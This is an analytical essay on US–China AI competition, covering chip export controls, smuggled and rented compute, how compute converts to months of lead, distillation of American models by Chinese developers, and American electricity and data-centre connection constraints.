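In the forecast, Chinese memory production catches up quickly while Huawei's processors fall further behind. The forecast assumes that CXMT increases its high-bandwidth memory production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, that Huawei gets 65% of that output by then, and that Nvidia takes 44% of the world's supply. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. In memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving users, its 2028 share would be 3.2% instead of 1%.

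Earlier forecasts underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now believes Huawei made about 800,000 that year. The council had calculated that even this number would amount to only 5% of Nvidia's computing power, so its conclusion still holds. Huawei has since announced that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investor site. Releasing the design earlier would improve each chip but would not add memory.

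### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have obtained many of their best chips through routes the controls failed to close. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can also differ for legal trade, for instance when goods pass through a third country, so the gap alone is weak evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling routes is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

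Some allegations involve larger flows of chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, sent about $12 billion of Nvidia chips to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026). At $20,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly the rate for Nvidia's newer racks, that sum would buy 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total. Older chips cost more for the same computing power, so the real number would be smaller, but Megaspeed alone would still account for much of the total. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed and have not proved the allegation.

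Renting chips abroad was easier and appeared to be legal. The 2023 rules barred exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention selling such a company computing time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. The Trump administration shelved it that May, so Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad.

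Malaysia became the largest centre of this trade. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that the country was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented foreign chips supply 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. ChinaTalk's totals imply about 36% for rented chips and 16% for smuggled ones. On either estimate, rented and smuggled chips together supply about half of China's AI computing power.

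A rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets rental directly by requiring a licence for chips in any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or end the service. BIS maintains that the 2023 rules had always forbidden such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expresses open disbelief at this claim.

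The effect will depend on enforcement and on an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also train advanced models. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that the Institute for Progress had expected China to add computing power equal to 1.3 million H100s in 2027, about half of it through remote access. Ending all new rentals would cut the increase to the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s, unless Chinese companies found chips elsewhere. People in the industry told Mint that some smaller data-centre operators may smuggle their chips into China once they lose their Chinese customers.

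### Have the controls worked?

Supporters, including the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that the controls limit China's share of compute and so preserve an American lead. Production figures support the first claim. Chinese factories cannot make equivalent chips in large numbers, largely because the controls deny them equipment and memory. The controls on finished chips have been less effective. In 2024 China legally received about a million Nvidia chips, mostly reduced versions, while Huawei made 200,000 of its own, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Part of today's shortage is also Beijing's choice, as the H200s in Hong Kong show. The size of the remaining compute gap does not by itself establish how many months of lead it gives the United States.

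Critics reply that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reports that Nvidia's share fell from about 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, and that the research firm Bernstein forecast 8% for 2026, with Huawei holding around half the market. Bernstein also expects that Chinese supply could exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Wccftech's *China AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*. These figures show that Chinese suppliers are winning their home market, but they don't measure how much computing power those suppliers provide. Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips this year, about a tenth of Nvidia's total revenue in a single quarter. A surplus in 2028 would require either faster memory production than Epoch AI assumes or very modest demand.

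Critics of the controls have a stronger case for the 2030s. Huawei is learning to stack processor layers, which would raise transistor density without the chipmaking machines China is barred from buying, and it plans to use the method in AI chips from 2030. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes bonding machines for such stacks, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Beijing set out to make its own chips well before the 2022 controls, but the controls gave Chinese AI developers, who had preferred Nvidia, a reason to buy from Huawei.

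The argument that export controls made Chinese developers more efficient rests largely on DeepSeek. The company reported training its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to work around the slower connections between the chips. Scarcity probably encouraged this work. But DeepSeek published its methods, and a technique that halves the computation needed for a given result also helps a competitor with ten times as many chips. It is unclear from the production and purchase data whether DeepSeek would have been less inventive with more hardware.

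The critics' prediction about revenue has so far had little support. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and its H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Yet its revenue from data-centre computing fell only 1% from the previous quarter, to $33.8 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed chips sold to China, about 2% of its $115.8 billion total, CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports. The bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no effect on total revenue because it has more orders than it can fill, but that reasoning holds only while the worldwide shortage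 lasts.

The controls have added to hostility between the United States and China, though both governments have kept it within limits. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and Beijing can again stop exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Three days after BIS released the rule, Trump and Xi Jinping held a notably friendly meeting in Shenzhen and promised closer cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Beijing has good reason to hold off on new mineral controls because they would wreck a trade truce it badly wants to keep.

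## How large a lead does more compute buy?

Analysts convert a compute advantage into months of lead using past test results. Scores on broad sets of tests have tended to rise with the logarithm of compute, so going from one unit of compute to two raises capability about as much as going from eight to sixteen. If the frontier also moves at a steady pace, each doubling adds a roughly fixed number of months to the lead.

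The Institute for Progress (IFP) has applied this to the United States and China. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips rented abroad, and that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so one doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. For any other ratio:

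lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

| American advantage in compute | Doublings | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.3 | 7.5 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 10.8 months |
| 16 times | 4 | 13 months |
| 32 times | 5 | 16.3 months |

The size of the lead depends on whether one compares countries or individual developers. AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, *Why America Wins*, gave the United States five times China's compute, but that national total includes compute used for advertising systems and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses a tenfold gap between frontier developers and their poorer competitors. A model's capability depends on how much compute a single developer can devote to it, so a country can partly make up for a small total by concentrating its chips. In AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers about two-thirds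 of its compute in one national project.

### What the conversion assumes

The formula assumes that compute grows equally fast in both countries and that both have the same algorithms. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation, so they act like extra chips, and researchers multiply the two into "effective compute". At 3.25 months per doubling, effective compute grows:

2^(12 ÷ 3.25) ≈ 13-fold a year

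If chips supply fourfold growth a year, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's compute spending is rising, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of about 3.2. Suppose algorithms instead improved tenfold a year and developers in both countries used them. Effective compute would then grow 40-fold a year, doubling about every 2.3 months, and a 16-fold advantage in chips would give a lead of only 9 months. American models would be just as much better at any given moment, but Chinese developers would need less time to reach the level those models had at that moment. Algorithms that only American developers had would lengthen the lead. At the original pace, one that doubled efficiency would add 3.25 months.

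A compute shortage also has effects beyond a gap in model quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more than any individual training run. A developer with few chips can still train one strong model but then struggle to run experiments or serve customers.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top-scoring model has always been American since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most leading open models are Chinese, but the two averages compare different groups of models and the second covers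 a much shorter period, so they don't show that the Chinese gap has shrunk from seven months to four.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimated a similar gap of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Government testers disagree on whether Chinese models are catching up. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening. The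 Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the center may have a political agenda and cites an independent index on which the gap had held fairly steady.

Developers' own results tend to be more flattering. DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to the leading American models, but the American center found it closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics. Moonshot made a similar claim for Kimi K3, but a joint American and British assessment placed it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations.

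The lead looks smallest when measured by user votes. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford HAI reported a gap of only 2.7% in March 2026, based on scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. User votes evidently fail to reflect differences that show up on harder tests. According to Epoch AI, voters also prefer GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini about 56% of the time, yet the two models are almost six points apart on its index.

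Even with an agreed test, the gap in months depends on which dates are compared. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago American models were as good as China's best model is today, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to match today's best American model. The two can differ considerably because progress comes in steps as new models are released.

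OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model came close in July 2025 with 145.3, about three months after o3's release. The gap is seven months if counted from o3's announcement in December 2024, although the released version may have differed from the one announced. In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2 still scored only 144.6. The confidence intervals of all three models overlap, so their order is uncertain.

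Release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the measured gap to account for this, based on its author's personal estimate.

### How Chinese developers keep up

If IFP is right about compute, China's lag is roughly half what its compute alone would predict. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. By IFP's conversion, that equals two doublings of compute, which 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes as the equivalent of giving Chinese developers four times as many chips.

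Many developers distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about what CNAS (2026) calls adversarial distillation, in which a company extracts a competitor's abilities without permission. Adversarial distillation saves the most compute in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Many of a model's attempts at this stage fail, and American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that collects a stronger model's worked solutions can skip much of this trial and error.

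DeepSeek tested distillation by training smaller models on the answers of its R1 model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3% and a student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3%. The gap was wider on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 71.5% and the same student 62.1%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA. Distillation can therefore look far more effective on a narrow test than it is overall. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that it makes a developer's compute go several times further, but not ten times. IFP's estimate of a factor of four is consistent with this, but the two estimates are not independent because both draw on the R1 experiments.

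Chinese companies appear to be collecting enough data for distillation. Toner's (2026) testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion word fragments from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. These counts rest on Anthropic's judgement of which customers were distilling, and several Chinese developers dispute that their progress depends on distillation.

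Some people who train models give distillation less weight than IFP does. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes from experience at the AI company Zyphra that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. He also thinks Chinese companies could hire experts to write comparable data, but distil because it is cheaper and easier. If so, losing access to American models would raise their costs without setting them back by the full 6.5 months. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert judges that the campaigns Anthropic described had a very mixed impact.

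Followers also benefit from waiting. American developers pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring). Suppliers often sell these more widely and for far less a few months later. Methods spread through publications, blog posts, departing employees and sometimes theft. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, some using several times less training compute. But even a follower that understands a new method immediately has to train a model with it, which may take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu also still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research.

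IFP's estimates are consistent with the measured gap, since 13 months minus 6.5 is close to the average of seven. ChinaTalk, however, adds two months to that average, for a true lead of nine, and suspects that all forms of following are worth more than 6.5 months to China. Without any following, the lead would then be at least 15.5 months, more than the 13 that IFP expects from compute. Either one of the estimates is too high or American developers have further advantages, such as better methods that they keep secret.

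### Closing off distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to hide their models' full reasoning and to look for users extracting data in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now obtain 90–99% less data, but it expects attackers to find ways around the new defences. Hiding the reasoning gives little protection in programming, because when Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees every action and can record it as training data. ChinaTalk considers programming the area where Chinese developers have copied most and come closest to the American frontier.

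On IFP's conversion, distillation helps China considerably more than rented chips do. Removing the 36% of China's computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to rental abroad would raise the American advantage from 16 times to 25 times and add about two months to the lead. The effect would be larger if the leading developers rent a larger share of their computing power than the national average. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported an estimate that the new rental rule and defences against distillation together could widen the gap to nine months. Zhipu had reportedly already delayed releases for lack of chips.

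### Does scarcity make developers more inventive?

Besides its workaround for slow connections between chips, DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. These methods also support the case that scarcity breeds invention. A developer short of chips can try riskier ideas, because a failed training run costs less than a frontier developer's, which would be many times larger.

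Epoch AI's Anson Ho replies that invention takes compute. AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, partly to check whether ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. Some algorithms also save more compute as training runs grow, which favours whoever has the most chips. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed the scaling laws, the first reasoning models and the transformer design behind today's language models. American companies can also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

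Ho's reply is persuasive about the average pace of invention, but a list of past breakthroughs cannot rule out the next one coming from a poorer company. He accepts that another advance as large as reasoning models could undermine his conclusion. Even such an advance would help China catch up only until American developers could copy it.

Some Chinese executives worry that copying keeps their companies in second place. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling outside models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that ByteDance could keep closing the gap with Claude by copying it but was unlikely to overtake it that way. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. If ByteDance keeps to the ban, its next models should give some evidence of how much distillation contributes.

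### What a few months are worth

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. If Chinese models reach each new level about half a year after American ones, the United States has each new ability to itself for only that long. That could be enough time to repair software before others have a model that can attack it, but it is a short time to build a lasting economic or military advantage, since armies and industries take years to adopt new technology.

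The lead would matter more if AI substantially accelerated AI research. Suppose that models above a certain level double the pace of progress, and that an American developer reaches this level seven months before its Chinese competitors. In those seven months it makes as much progress as it would have made in 14 months at the old pace. Once the Chinese developers reach the same level and speed up too, they are still seven months behind, but the gap in capability is twice as large as before. It keeps growing only if the leader has a further advantage, for example if each better model speeds up research even more, or if the leader has more chips and can run many more AI researchers. A developer in that position might also keep its best models to itself so that competitors can't distil them.

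Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from tighter restrictions on Chinese competitors, argues that the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and that this would be a great advantage. The lower figure is close to what IFP expects from compute alone. By the same conversion, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times as much compute as China has, so the upper figure probably depends on AI accelerating American research much more than Chinese research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the acceleration from AI to be perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Chinese developers have also said their models are speeding up their research, but they have fewer chips and so can run fewer copies.

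## Does electricity limit the United States as chips limit China?

China generates far more electricity than the United States and builds power plants much faster. Several American executives argue that a lack of power will therefore hold back AI in the United States as severely as a lack of chips does in China. Whether they are right depends more on how quickly a company can get electricity to a particular site than on how much the country has.

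### How much power each country has

*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated about 10,600 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, which therefore generated about 4,400 TWh. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 TWh that year, and AI accounts for only part of that. The world's roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centres could use at most 263 TWh a year if they ran without a break, or 6% of American generation.

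China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to official figures in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Delaware Valley Journal reports that China added 429 gigawatts in 2024, ten times as much as the United States. The research firm BloombergNEF projects that China will add more than 3,400 gigawatts over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States. The Chinese government's target for 2026 to 2030 is much lower, at 1,500 gigawatts.

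These figures overstate how much energy China gains. Capacity is the most a plant can produce at any moment, and wind and solar plants usually produce far less. They made up 83% of China's additions in 2024, or about 356 gigawatts. If they average 20% of their maximum output, which is an assumption but an ordinary rate, their yearly production is:

356 GW × 20% × 8.76 ≈ 620 TWh

The wind and solar plants that China built in one year produce more electricity than all the world's data centres use, even though gas or nuclear plants of the same capacity, running at 80%, would produce four times as much.

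China also keeps more plants in reserve. David Fishman, an electricity specialist at the consultancy The Lantau Group, told Roytburg (2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*) that China has always had about twice the capacity it needs, while American regional grids typically keep a 15% margin. If his figure counts wind and solar plants at full capacity, China's margin is much smaller on a windless evening, but Fishman adds that idle coal plants could cover a shortfall.

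Data centres also account for less of the strain on China's grid. BloombergNEF expects them to make up 38% of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 6% in China, where industry and electric vehicles add much more.

### What delays an American data centre

Before a large data centre can draw power from the public network, the grid operator must study its effect on other users. Engineers simulate power flows at peak demand with the new site running, look for lines and transformers that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading them. The developer then decides whether to pay or withdraw. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue, because those studies assumed the upgrades would go ahead. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes a wind farm that was already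 running when a new study raised its bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million.

The best figures on waiting times are for power plants, which have a separate but similar queue. The median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. These delays also affect data centres, since new demand eventually needs new supply. PJM, which runs the country's largest grid, stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, holds auctions to secure generating capacity in advance. Its auction for 2027–28 fell 6,600 megawatts short of what the grid needs to be reliable, according to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026).

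Many of the requests in these queues will never become data centres. Some developers apply before they have a customer, and others apply in several places for the same project. In August 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests from large users for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of these requests came from data centres. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Even the top tier would raise the state's peak demand by almost three-quarters.

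Construction starts after approval and can take longer than the studies. The International Energy Agency estimates that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* reports that the wait for a large transformer has grown from months to years and that gas turbines are even scarcer. The United States imports many of its transformers, some from China.

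### Federal rules and the Texas pause

The Trump administration wants large electricity users connected to the grid faster. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider national rules for connecting users above 20 megawatts, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). In December FERC told PJM to offer data centres built beside power plants a choice of services under which they agree to limit what they draw from the grid, which reduces the need for upgrades.

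On 18 June 2026 FERC required each of the other grid operators under its authority to show that its rules dealt adequately with large users or to propose new ones (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation*, 2026). This was less than the administration had wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). FERC's David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

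Four months later FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. The division of authority between Washington and the states therefore limits how much a federal push can speed things up.

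Texas has the country's fastest-growing data-centre market and a grid largely outside FERC's control. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists the information he wanted, including each project's owners, financing, power and water use, and plans to protect its neighbours. ERCOT postponed its first group study and stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits.

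The permits resumed on 16 November. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the first appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. But a building permit does not entitle anyone to draw power, and National Law Review found no sign by late November that ERCOT had resumed grid connections. Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the pause on connections never applied to projects that supply all their own electricity, so the pause gives developers another reason to build private power plants.

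Regulators have at least obtained more information. In the audit, 95% of projects responded, whereas only 28 of 377 data-centre companies had answered an earlier state survey. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had said they would let ERCOT publish their answers. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December, but connections may not restart soon after that, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office on 19 January, has promised her own moratorium.

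### The local votes of November 2026

On 3 November voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres, and nearly all the results went against the industry. The widely reported tally of 44 out of 45 is consistent with a count by Rosebud Consulting. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites that count for 44 approved restrictions and names one community that voted the other way, Harwood in North Dakota. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives 40 out of 41. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that the election website Ballotpedia counts 46 out of 47 decided measures for the whole of 2026. All three counts have the same single exception.

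*Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across the ballot measures rejected data-centre development. Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, approved bans with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Ohio residents complained most about rising electricity bills, but also about noise, pollution, water use and secretive dealings between officials and developers, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

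The votes will probably take little compute away from AI developers in the next year or two. Many measures only cap a site's size, typically at 25 megawatts, or apply only for periods such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and WVXU expects those with permits or under construction in Ohio to proceed largely as planned. Before the election, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the industry expects to come online by 2027.

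Sites planned for the end of the decade are more exposed to bans, because many still need local consent. Each ban raises the value of sites that already have permits and power, which favours companies that secured them early. OpenAI and Anthropic have started looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest projects face delays. Some of these sites would fit under a 25-megawatt cap, but it would take 40 sites at that cap to reach a gigawatt.

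### Ways to get power sooner

Many developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. It planned to keep them as a backup once the grid connection was ready. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering off-grid power, although grid power is on average cheaper and more reliable. Companies that order turbines now also have to wait for them. On-site gas generation brings pollution closer to residents, and Black-led groups in Memphis challenged xAI over it.

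Solar panels and batteries are easier to obtain because factories mass-produce them and crews can install them quickly. In Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power*, former officials from both parties recommend both, though one official, Neil Chatterjee, thinks some new gas plants will also be necessary. Texas had almost no grid batteries in 2020, but by October 2025 its batteries could supply 8.6 gigawatts. Batteries can store energy for use a few hours later, but they can't replace a power plant during a cloudy week. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, a battery that could run a one-gigawatt site for four hours would cost $1 billion. President Trump's opposition to renewable energy has also exposed solar and wind projects to delays and cancellations.

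A data centre can also connect sooner if it agrees to use less power at critical times. Utilities build the grid for a few peak hours a year. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on ERCOT, the main Texas grid, went unused half the time. A site that switches to batteries or pauses some of its work during the peaks can use lines that already exist. For this reason, Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* describes AI as a potential "shock absorber" for the grid. Texas already requires large new users to accept disconnection in an emergency. Engineers can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, but a company serving customers has to move their requests to another site or delay the responses.

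Developers could spread the demand over many places. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a design for a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they resort to this. The record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which so far supports that forecast.

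Developers could also build abroad, and Gulf states are offering them energy and capital. But projects in the United States still move faster than those in most other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so building abroad does not guarantee an earlier start, even without a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. In Southeast Asia, Singapore stopped approving new data centres for three years because it lacked power, and Malaysia now approves them only where there is more power and water than residents need.

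### The price of power and the cost of waiting

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running all year would pay:

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $0.53 billion

Filling the site with chips costs far more. At the density of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, a gigawatt of computing equipment provides as much computing power as 864,000 H100s. Nvidia's newer racks cost somewhat less than $20,000 per H100-equivalent, so the racks for a gigawatt would alone cost up to $17 billion. The whole Abilene campus, with a peak load of 1.2 gigawatts, should cost well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt.

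If the campus lasts five years, it costs about $6.7 billion per gigawatt each year, more than twelve times the electricity bill. Doubling the price of power would raise the combined cost by only about 7%. Data centres in China can pay less than half the American rate, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*. At half the rate, a company would save about $0.26 billion per gigawatt a year, a useful saving but too small to decide where it builds.

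A delay is much more expensive. A finished site that waits a year for power loses a fifth of its working life, again about $6.7 billion per gigawatt. Paying three times the normal price of electricity for all five years would cost its owner less, an extra $5.3 billion. Shutting down for 1% of the year to ease pressure on the grid would waste only about $67 million. A developer that sees the delay coming can order its chips later and avoid most of the loss, but it still falls behind rivals that have power.

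These sums explain why AI companies install expensive turbines and why residents object to their arrival. Households cannot absorb higher electricity prices as easily as AI companies can. Roytburg reports that a typical Ohio household paid at least $15 a month more in summer 2025 because of data centres. In PJM's 2025 auction, electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion for guaranteed capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before.

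### Can cheap power make up for weak chips?

A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many. Each chip does part of the calculation and sends its results to the others. With fast enough connections, a large group of weak chips can do the work of a small group of strong ones. Huawei builds its large systems of linked Ascend chips this way.

The method uses more electricity partly because SMIC's older manufacturing process produces transistors that need more energy for each operation. The additional chips also need more network equipment, and they can spend more of their time waiting for data. The estimates for Huawei's Horinger site and OpenAI's Abilene site, which count only computing equipment, translate into these running costs:

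| | Huawei, Horinger | OpenAI, Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 480 | 864 |
| Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Yearly power cost at $60 per MWh | about $1,100 | about $610 |
| Yearly power cost at $30 per MWh | about $550 | about $300 |

If Huawei pays half OpenAI's price for electricity, its power bill for the same nominal computing is slightly lower, at $550 compared with $610. Cheap electricity can therefore cancel out the higher running cost, but it does very little to offset the cost of the hardware. Spread over five years, the cost of building Horinger comes to nearly $16,000 a year per H100-equivalent.

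China could easily power everything Huawei makes. If its 2026 output, equal to about 880,000 H100s, is as efficient as the chips in Horinger, running it all would take:

880,000 ÷ 480 per megawatt ≈ 1,800 megawatts

Over a year this comes to about 16 TWh, or 0.15% of China's electricity. Cooling and other equipment might raise the share to 0.2%. If Huawei matched Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as its current ones, they would need about 48 gigawatts, or 420 TWh a year, which is still only 4% of Chinese generation. China has enough electricity for an AI industry many times larger than its chip supply allows.

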